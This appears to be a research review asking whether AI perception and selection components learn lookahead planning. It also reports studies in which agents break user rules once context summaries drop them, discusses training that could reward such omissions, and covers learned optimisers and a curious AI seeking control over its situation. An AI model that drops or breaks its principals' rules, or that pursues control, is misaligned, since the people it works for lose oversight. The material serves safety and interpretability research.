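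Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81 per cent of the instructions, a far higher share than in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests. However, the sessions involved different models, and more than a third of the instructions described features rather than side constraints.

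Task scores hold up partly because an agent that no longer has the details of a feature can reread its own files. It may not be able to recover a rule this way if the user stated it only once, in conversation.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent may behave well even without a rule, so Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often a missing rule leads to a violation. In each of nine tasks, an agent first receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later gets a request that would break it. Seven models made 27 attempts each. They never broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of attempts. When Chen gave them no rule, they took the action it would have forbidden in 47 per cent of attempts.

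In 81 of the compacted attempts, Chen checked whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 attempts where the summary kept it and in 40 per cent of the 63 where it did not. Chen also edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of attempts when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back, which is strong evidence that the omission itself caused the violations.

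Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 attempts with its own summaries and in 8 of 15 with summaries by DeepSeek-V4. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing secrets, which models often follow without instruction.

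Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. With a 300-word limit on each summary, 88 per cent of the rules survived and agents broke 7 per cent. With a 15-word limit, 23 per cent survived and agents broke 28 per cent.

The most effective remedies do not depend on the summariser. Chen's method copies the rules word for word into the context after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in the main test, and agents still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions. However, someone must first identify the rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a small model to do this, which reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list. The list contained more than 90 per cent of the constraints in all three settings. Adding it to the summary raised the share of compliant choices on a two-option test from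 about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent.

Other remedies helped less. Telling the summariser to look for constraints still left retention below 40 per cent on the chats. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context. Salle and colleagues tried several other forms of compaction, including one that saved the full history to a file. They compared these only on task scores, and none did better than ordinary summarising.

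### Favouring the task without planning

A model that keeps the task but drops the rules when it summarises a long context shows a form of goal-sensitivity. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. A stricter test of goal-sensitivity would keep the history the same, change the task that follows and check whether the summary changes.

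A greedy selector with no lookahead, rating each sentence by its relevance to the current step, would keep a description of the fault being fixed and drop a rule about emails from hours earlier. A summariser that anticipated a later chance to delete emails, and had the goal of following the user's wishes, would have a reason to keep that rule.

The losses are also poor evidence that a model aims to escape its rules. One method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested keeps the last five turns of a conversation and drops everything else. It has no aims, yet it lost nearly every constraint that came at the start. Language models were also more likely to keep constraints that came late in the context, and they lost harmless preferences as well as restrictions. The evidence for such an aim would be better if a model dropped obstructive rules more often than harmless ones of the same length and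 position.

Training on task success could produce summaries that omit a rule, even if the model does no lookahead when it runs. Training will favour such summaries if the rule blocks an easy route to the reward and the reward does not depend on obeying it. Li, Hou and colleagues' reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, so it would encourage the model to keep a rule in its summaries only if breaking that rule made the task fail.

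### Queries that make other queries possible

A model can recover some lost information, or find information it never had, by searching files, document collections or the web. Each query is a sensing action, and some queries help only by making a better query possible.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) give an example in which their search agent was asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who passed bills on global warming. The agent's first search returned a passage that named the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. That passage alone was not enough to answer the question, but the agent used the name in its next query and found the party.

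The first query is like the wide crop of the four pumps. A greedy selector that scores queries by what they reveal about the party would give it almost no value. If the score also counts information about who the governor was, the query scores well without any search, just as the XOR problem needed no search once looks were scored on the pair of coins. An agent that habitually looks up unknown names could also make this query without planning the next one.

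To estimate how common such passages are, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. They counted a document as useful to the search if deleting it made the results worse on balance, judged by the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns. Across 1,000 questions, the agent read a document 23,322 times. In 35.7 per cent of these cases, the document was useful to the search but did not help a model that saw only the document and the question. A document's usefulness to the search was almost uncorrelated with its usefulness to that model.

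That percentage is uncertain. It fell to 27.2 per cent under a different measure of how useful a document is on its own. The count also included any net benefit, however small, and an agent's search can vary by chance between runs, so some of those benefits may be due to chance. The only agent tested was a 7-billion-parameter model, and the questions came from HotpotQA, a collection built to require more than one document.

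*IG-Search* (2026) reports that, at the start of training, the first search gave the model an average of about 0.45 nats of information about the answer, and the second gave almost none. A greedy selector may therefore do well on many questions, but an average can't show how often the first search was useful only because of a later one.

### Rewarding each search

As in visual search, outcome-only reward teaches the model nothing when every attempt at a question gets the same score. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, add a reward for each search turn:

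rₜ = log p(answer | turns 1 to t) − log p(answer | turns 1 to t − 1)

Here log p is the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The reward for the last turn, in which the model answers, depends on how closely its answer matches the correct one. Training credits each turn with its own reward plus all later rewards.

In one of their examples, the question asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The model searched for Augusta Marie, then for her parents and then for her mother's date of birth. The three searches earned −0.39, 0.45 and 0.78. The first looks like a mistake if the reward covers only its own turn, but with the later gains its total is 0.84. (The actual method also rescales the rewards within each group of attempts and adds the reward for the answer.)

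The intermediate terms in this sum cancel, so a query's total is the log probability at the end of the search minus the log probability just before the query. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) treat retrieval as a POMDP and prove the corresponding result for reductions in uncertainty. They also point out that a reward for lower uncertainty can encourage a model to become confident in a wrong answer. They reward increases in the probability of the correct answer, as Wang, Dai and colleagues do.

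Including later gains in a query's reward can teach a model to make an opening query that helps only later. It can also reward a useless opening query when later ones succeed, as outcome-only reward did with lucky crops. *CIGPO* (2026) instead rewards each turn only for its own gain, so a query gets no reward for making a later one possible.

Wang, Dai and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search the web and tested them on seven sets of questions. The scores measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones:

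| Reward | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

For the larger model, rewarding both information gain and the final answer, instead of the final answer alone, added an average of 11 points on the four datasets that require several steps and fewer than 5 on the three that usually need one. This would be expected if the method teaches the model to search in stages. But more frequent feedback could also explain the improvement, because information gain differs between attempts even when every final answer is wrong. All the versions that rewarded information gain counted later gains in full, so the comparison does not show how much counting them this way contributed.

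The method also needs a known answer for every training question, and it penalises the model for finding a different correct answer. For a training question about who wrote *Childhood*, the recorded answer was Leo Tolstoy. The model found a book of that title by Nathalie Sarraute, and its search was scored −0.81.

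## How training could put a planner inside a perception component

An engineer can write lookahead into a component on purpose, as Bilal and colleagues did with LORE-KV. There is also an argument that training will tend to produce it whether or not anyone intends it:

1. A perception component can't process everything, so it has to select.
2. The worth of a selection depends on the task and on later selections.
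3. Training rewards selections that are worth more.
4. The best way to make such selections is to look ahead.
5. Training therefore favours planning in the selector.

The first three premises hold for many systems, but not all. The fourth is the weakest because a learned multi-step policy can also make far-sighted choices.

### Why a component would have to choose well

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues for the early premises. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed that people could build AI as a tool that only calculates and reports. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern replies that a system confined to prediction or classification still has choices to make, and that making them well improves its predictions.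 The essay lists attention among the actions "internal to a computation", along with deciding how long to compute and what to read from memory.

Gwern also gives a short proof that a system able to act never does worse than one that can't, provided it has enough training data to learn when to decline to act. By declining whenever acting doesn't help, it can match the system that can't act. The proof supports giving a perception system choices, but it doesn't show that the system has to plan them.

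One of the essay's examples shows how much a choice can achieve without foresight. If each new job joins one of n queues at random, the longest expected delay grows roughly as log n / log log n. If it joins the shorter of two random queues, the delay grows only as log log n, and comparing three or more queues adds little. Joining the shorter queue is a greedy rule because it compares the queues as they are and ignores later arrivals.

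Limits do force selection, but it can happen outside the perception component. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the learned core of an AI agent from the engineered software around it, which may control what stays in memory, which tools are available and when the agent stops. If a developer's program cuts every photograph into tiles in the same way, the network has no tile choices to plan.

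The second premise is true in decision theory, but how much planning helps depends on the task. Greedy selection did almost as well as lookahead on many real tabular datasets, but failed on the XOR problem. When later selections barely affect the value of the current one, a planner gets little more reward than a greedy selector.

Training doesn't always reward better selections. DeepSeek's indexer learns to imitate the main attention, so it isn't directly rewarded for correct answers. Several image models did learn to choose crops from a reward based only on outcomes, but some of them learned to request crops without using what the crops showed.

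### Conditions for a learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes when training might produce a network that searches internally. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on the system's internal process rather than its results, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a good shape, but it does no searching itself.

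This definition of an optimiser is broader than "lookahead planner". A network that scores 36 possible crops against an internal objective and picks the best is an optimiser, but if it scores only the next crop, it is also a greedy selector, not a lookahead planner. An argument that training produces optimisers therefore doesn't establish that it produces planners.

Hubinger and colleagues start from the fact that the work of finding good behaviour can happen during training or when the network runs. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the tasks come in N kinds that each need a completely different behaviour. Training spends f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs, and divides the remainder among the N kinds of task. The total for each task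 is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

They assume that training will settle on the x that maximises this total. They leave f unspecified, but setting P to 1,000 and f(x) to 10x² shows how the balance shifts:

| Kinds of task (N) | Bits per task from training | Bits per task from search at run time (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.75 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 200 | 0 | 10 |

With ten kinds of task, stored habits do nearly all the work. With 200, training puts everything into building the search.

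Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it depends heavily on the assumption that each kind of task needs its own behaviour. But visual searches have much in common. Starting with a wide crop may help find pumps, number plates and shop signs alike, so N could be quite small even for a million different questions.

They also list features of the network and its training that affect whether search will develop:

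| Feature | Effect on learned search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards simple solutions | favours it | a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze |
| Memory between steps | favours it | the network can save partial results and continue |
| Ability to express many algorithms | favours it | training has more procedures to find |
| Penalty on running time | discourages it | training works out rules in advance |
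| Search already written into the system | discourages it | a second search adds less |

By these criteria, a sparse-attention indexer is a poor candidate because it has to score a long text quickly for every new token and keeps no working notes. A general language model that writes out its reasoning between crops is a much better candidate because it has varied tasks, a written memory and time to compute.

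A search procedure may be hard for training to find even if it would be useful, because gradient training changes a network in small steps and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. However, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that a recurrent network learning Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, began to develop planning structures in the first 1 per cent of training. A badly pushed box can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning has a greater advantage in Sokoban than it would in many perception tasks.

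### The dispute over LeCun's modules

After Yann LeCun, then at Meta, published a design for autonomous AI in 2022, people debated whether a system that already contains a planner needs another in its perception component. In the design, a perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what would happen next. A cost module supplies the costs, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A configurator adjusts all the other modules, so it can tune perception to the task.

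*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post, notes that if all the planning happens in the actor, people can inspect a plan before the system carries it out. But the post warns that if designers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator might learn to influence the system's behaviour directly, which would blur the boundaries between the modules.

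In the comments, one reader worried that a part labelled "world model" might contain learned optimisers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was moderately optimistic that it could remain just a world model, because designers can tailor a module's data structure and algorithm narrowly to its job. Another commenter thought extra optimisers were unlikely in a system that already had one, and asked what would create the pressure for more. The reply was that every module needs to optimise something to do its job.

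The bottle cap example shows that something can be optimised without being an optimiser, a distinction that reply misses. Training optimises each module for its job, but a module needs to search when it runs only if its job requires it. Recognising a pedestrian probably doesn't require search, but deciding which parts of several video streams to process in the next second might, if each part reveals where to look next.

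The point about an existing optimiser is stronger, and it agrees with what Hubinger and colleagues say about built-in search. But it covers only the choices the built-in search makes. If the actor plans how a car moves but the perception module chooses which video to process, training can still reward the module for planning those choices.

Byrnes's optimism is most plausible for a module with a fixed form of output and its own training target, such as predicting the next observation. The configurator is harder to keep narrow because it receives information from every module and adjusts them so that the whole system succeeds. LeCun's design doesn't specify how the configurator would learn to do this, so the design alone can't settle the dispute.

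### Far-sighted choices without a search

Far-sighted selection does not always require planning at run time, contrary to what premise 4 assumes. The design of experiments provides a counterexample. In an adaptive experiment, researchers choose each measurement based on earlier results, usually by calculating which next measurement should be most informative. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to choose. During training, the network ran simulated experiments from start to finish, and gradients adjusted it to increase the information gained over the whole sequence. Once trained, it chose each measurement in a single pass.

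Their simplest case has one hidden source on a line, most probably near 0, and two measurements to locate it. The best single measurement is at 0. The trained network first measured at about −0.4, which is worse by itself but allows a better second measurement. Foster and colleagues explain the principle with the example of cutting a line twice to make the pieces as equal as possible. A greedy cutter starts in the middle and can then no longer reach the best result, which comes from cutting at one third and two thirds.

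In a harder case, with two sources on a plane and 30 measurements, the network learned to search in a spiral until it detected a strong signal and then to measure repeatedly nearby. It made all 30 choices in about 0.05 seconds. A method that optimised each measurement during the experiment took 8,963 seconds and gained less information. This result shows that far-sighted optimisation can happen during training and produce a rule that runs very quickly. It doesn't show that stored policies beat lookahead, because the slower method was greedy.

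*Look Before You Act* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar system, in which a perception module is trained to move a camera on a robot's wrist before the robot touches anything. From a single query, made up of a colour image, a depth image and an instruction such as "pick up a cup", the module generates a sequence of 30 camera positions, each conditioned on the ones before. It learned from 20,000 simulated examples of camera movements and another 1,200 for the physical robot.

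The module can produce this path without comparing it with others, although the path looks like a plan because it specifies 30 positions in advance. The module also never revises the path in response to what the camera sees on the way. Any foresight in the path can come from the training examples. Longer paths did help the robot, which succeeded on one set of tasks 57 per cent of the time with 5 positions and 78 per cent with 30.

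Neither experiment rules out that the network compares possible futures somewhere in its layers, because neither group looked for this. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a broader case, in which recurrent networks learned to forage in a simulated landscape. The networks returned to useful places and explored where they were uncertain, although their training included no explicit world model.

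### Does a good enough policy contain a planner anyway?

A defender of premise 4 could say that a policy can't be far-sighted on many tasks unless it knows what its actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query this agent can work out the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

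√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and observe which one it pursues. Since a competent agent usually pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, many such choices narrow down the probabilities. For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most 0.37 if the agent can handle goals of 5 steps and 0.11 if it can handle 51. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results give no information about these probabilities.

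The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, but a perception component by definition does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

The theorem implies that a perception component that serves many different multi-step goals well must contain the information a planner would need, even if the component is a stored policy. But the theorem concerns what an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices, not what the agent calculates when it makes them. It also applies only to agents that accept a wide range of goals, so it doesn't cover Foster and colleagues' network, whose goal is always to gain information about the sources.

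### When search should beat stored habits

Search has the clearest advantage when a situation differs from those in training. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) takes policies like those Foster and colleagues developed and keeps training them during the experiment. Partway through, the software updates its belief, uses it to simulate possible remaining measurements, and retrains the policy on the simulations. This is a form of planning at run time, although it adjusts a whole policy instead of comparing individual steps.

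With one hidden source and ten measurements, updating the policy after the sixth measurement raised the total information gain from 7.0 to 7.8. In a 20-question survey about whether people prefer money now or later, updating it after the tenth question raised the gain from 4.8 to 6.7. When Hedman and colleagues drew the sources' positions from a distribution far from the one used in training, the fixed policy gained almost no information, while the updated one still gained some.

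Long sequences also favour search, because the number of possible histories grows with every step and training can cover only a small share of them. When Hedman and colleagues doubled the survey to 40 questions without retraining the original policy, it learned little from the later questions, while the updated policy kept learning.

A stored policy can do worse than a greedy method if training goes badly. In a third task, about how people value baskets of goods, the stored policy gained 10 to 11 units of information and the greedy method about 13. Hedman and colleagues blame abrupt changes in the training objective, which often left the policy stuck at a mediocre solution. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that such policies may also have trouble when the options are discrete, as with a fixed list of questions, because the usual training relies on gradients, though newer methods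 address this.

Search needs time and a reliable way to score possible futures. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) tested the same trained networks with and without search. Each network scores the available moves in a puzzle. Without search, the program makes the highest-scoring move. With search, it explores sequences of moves and uses the scores to decide which to extend.

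| Puzzles | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size as in training | 68% | 100% |
| PushWorld (a harder relative of Sokoban) | 47% | 100% |
| Sokoban, much larger than in training | 14% | 32% |
| Deliveries, much larger than in training | 73% | 57% |
| Stacking blocks, much larger than in training | 100% | 79% |

Search solved every Sokoban puzzle of the familiar size but took about six times as long on average. It made results worse on the block puzzles, where the networks had trained with at most 29 blocks and were tested with up to 488. Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. Large puzzles allow so many moves that the search ran into its limits. Search also has to compare distant positions, but the network had become better at ranking the moves in one position, which is all it needs to choose a move without search.

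The whole board is visible in these puzzles, so the results apply to perception only by analogy. The researchers also wrote the search program themselves and used it to train the networks, so even the habits that worked without search came from planning during training.

Premise 4 therefore needs conditions. Looking ahead is likely to be the best method if the tasks vary in ways that training didn't cover, early selections affect much later ones, and the component has spare time and a good way to judge outcomes. Otherwise, a stored policy may be as good or better. The two methods also work well together. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the strongest chess engines that year combined search with a network's stored estimates of how good each position is.

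A general model that spends several minutes investigating an unfamiliar set of documents comes closest to meeting all the conditions. The argument gives some reason to expect training to produce a planner in such a model, but it shows a tendency at most, because training may first produce a habit that works well enough that no planner develops.

### From planning observations to planning the world

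A component that plans its own glances isn't necessarily planning to change anything. The POMDP model makes the difference exact. In a pure sensing problem, the next state s′ doesn't depend on the action:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s) for every action a

The action affects only what the system observes, so looking ahead means comparing possible beliefs, and no plan changes what happens in the scene. If some action does affect the next state, the same search program with the same objective will take that into account.

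In the chemical plant example, a small change could lead the camera's controller to operate the valve as well as observe it. A look with the camera that is right 95 per cent of the time removes, on average, 0.30 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the valve is open. Suppose an engineer connects the controller to the valve, and the controller's objective is to be as certain as possible about the valve's current position. The controller would close the valve, because commanding it to close removes all 0.47 bits. Its objective would be the same as before and would not include the plant's output. If the objective were instead to determine whether the valve was open at noon, closing it afterwards would not reduce the uncertainty.

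Gwern repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI built only to answer questions could make the questions easier by simplifying or controlling whatever they are about. A system's reports can also affect the world. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic.

Byrnes makes a related argument in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun suggests building curiosity into his proposed system as one of its drives. Byrnes replies that a curious system might conclude that people won't give it enough new things to explore, and so might try to gain control over its own situation. This would take much more than the ability to plan where to look. The system would need to predict how people behave, have actions that influence them, and plan far enough ahead to benefit from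 influencing them.

Physical sensors often affect the world in small ways. When Geng and colleagues moved a robot's wrist camera to a better view, they also moved the arm. The robot's success rate fell from 46.3 to 11.5 per cent in simulations that began from disturbed arm positions, because its action policy had never learned to start from them. After they retrained the policy on such positions, the rate rose to 72.7 per cent. On the physical robot, with the target partly or mostly hidden, successes rose from 35 to 83 out of 90 attempts.

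A control experiment on one set of tasks separated the effect of the view from that of the arm's position. The robot succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time with ordinary training, 54.6 per cent when it trained from the later arm positions but with a default view, and 78.2 per cent with the chosen view as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from the view. But training the camera module directly on the robot's success would reward it for both effects, so it could learn to put the arm in a convenient place even where the view was no better. Geng and colleagues avoided this by training the module on examples of camera movements and adapting the action policy to the module.

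For a language model, the boundary lies largely in the surrounding software, which determines what tool calls such as a document search or an email do. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a range of designs, from services such as the proposed Scientist AI, where people keep control of action, to agents that learn most of that control themselves. A developer can move a model along this range by adding a tool, without further training. The camera module couldn't use an email tool, because it can output only camera positions. A general model can read the tool's description and use it at once, and any ability it has to plan a series of searches may then apply to a series of emails.

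## Testing whether a component looks ahead

A stored policy can copy a planner's choices, so researchers who study games and language models have begun to look inside networks for signs of later moves or words. Their methods could also work on a component that chooses what to observe.

### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Behaviour can show whether a component looks ahead only where greedy and far-sighted selectors would choose differently, and both would show many of the most striking habits. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) trained a network whose vision, like a person's, is sharp only near the centre of gaze. It learned to avoid returning to places it had just looked at, and it picked more informative places than hand-written rules did. But *Optimal control of eye-movements during visual search* (2017) compared a greedy rule with a policy trained to do well over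 a whole search, and both avoided places they had already visited.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. To test for foresight, researchers record the activity before the network makes its first choice and train the probe to predict a later one. The probe might work out the later choice by itself, so they also train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activity of a network with random weights, and compare the scores. A clear advantage over these controls shows that the original network's activity contains information about the later choice, though the network may not use it.

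Interventions test whether the network uses a representation. In activation patching, researchers replace some of the network's activity with activity from another run. In steering, they add a chosen pattern, often the one that the probe learned to recognise. If changing the representation of a later choice alters the present choice, the network was relying on that representation, but this doesn't show that it compared possible futures.

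### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves. They removed the search and kept the network, which proposes a move from a single view of the board, so any look-ahead had to happen within its 15 layers.

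"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela, a chess network, on about 22,500 puzzles selected from 900,000 online. It excludes puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and puzzles that Leela got wrong. Each remaining puzzle is paired with a slightly different position, made for example by removing a piece, that changes Leela's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network's. Leela keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so activity from the altered position can be patched into its processing of the original one square at a time.

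The third move is the player's next turn, counting the opponent's reply as the second. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

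Jenner and colleagues chose positions that were likely to need look-ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it. They also followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves.

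A network can also look ahead and then not use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had ended at each layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. Patching produced the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles that Leela solved.

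The later layers favoured safe moves, but 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. A sensing component could fail in the same way if a strong habit of checking the most likely place overrode a better plan. A test of behaviour alone would then class the component as greedy.

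### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have also found evidence of comparison in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search or a model of the game. For each square of the board, one probe used the network's activity at that square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another probe predicted the agent's own steps.

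Both probes did far better than probes given only the raw board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra time.

Bush and colleagues then steered the agent in 200 levels where it normally pushed a box to its target by a short route but could have taken a longer one. To the agent's activations for squares on the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never". To those for the box's square, they added its pattern for the first push of the long route. When they made these edits in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns of similar size. Because part of the edit specified the first push, the result doesn't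 isolate the influence of later pushes.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels and a network of the same design with 1.29 million parameters. Their probe predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also measured how often steering with each probe changed the agent's action as intended. The prediction scores below are F1 scores, which fall with both false alarms and misses and have a maximum of 100.

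| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Steering worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe could predict fairly well which box would move next, but steering with it almost never worked. The success rate for box pushes understates their influence, because the agent often refused a push that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

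Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held several plans at once and chose between them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reported a closer study of the same network. Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a map with one number per square, and 59 of them hold planned moves that researchers could read directly. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and to a random 37 of the 59 by 41.3 per cent.

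The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the inhibitory connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence of a lookahead planner, since the network represented two futures and selected one before acting.

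The network compares routes crudely. Each step in the game carries a penalty of 0.1, but the strength of a route's activity does not reflect its length, so the internal score does not match the training reward. The network usually chooses short routes because it finishes building them first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

### Rhymes and code in language models

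A language model writes one token at a time but may select a later word in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for concluding that a model has done this. First, before the model writes the word, its activity must contain a feature (a pattern that another network has learned to pick out) that makes the word more likely. Second, suppressing that feature early must change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the text.

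Lindsey and colleagues showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" gave the line a different ending. A later test used the same first line with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature in Gemma was active before the second line and also changed the line's ending when suppressed. Its features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word.

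The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In a task to sort a list by the second element of each entry, it wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction containing the number 1. Suppressing the feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Nainani and colleagues left some cases undecided, including cases where the later word already appeared in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense.

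In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied probes and patching to the same place in much larger models. They gave each model the first line of a couplet and read its activity at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the positions just after it. On ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each word is, so the signal at the line break was specific to rhyming.

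Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the completions switched to the new rhyme. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent. Most of the effect passed through five attention heads that carry information from the first line's last word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activity at the line break switched almost no completions, although replacing it at the first line's last word worked well.

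Those two models apparently look back at the first line when they produce the rhyme. The information at the line break may be there only because they attend to the nearby rhyme word. Similarly, an image model that can reread the question and the first view might contain information about its second crop without using it to choose the first.

### A network that picks one item at a time

Networks that plan delivery routes are a closer parallel to a sensing component, because they also pick from a list of options one at a time. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks trained to find short tours of 100 points. In one, LEHD, a probe could predict the point two steps ahead with about 80 per cent accuracy, and it recovered some information about points up to four or five steps ahead. In the other two,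 AM and POMO, which mostly sweep round the map in a fixed direction, the probe's accuracy fell sharply beyond the next point.

To test whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues generated an alternative route by having the network continue from its second-ranked next point. They then returned to the original choice and steered the representations of the points two to five steps along the alternative route. This shifted LEHD towards the alternative, but random patterns and edits to points much further along did not. Because the edit leaves both candidates for the next step unchanged, this design isolates the influence of later picks better than the Sokoban steering did.

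LEHD learned from example solutions, while AM and POMO learned by reinforcement learning, so a network can acquire foresight without being trained on reward. The comparison can't show which kind of training favours foresight, because LEHD also has far more of its layers in the part that runs at every step. All three networks receive every point at the start, so picking a point reveals nothing new.

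### A protocol for a sensing component

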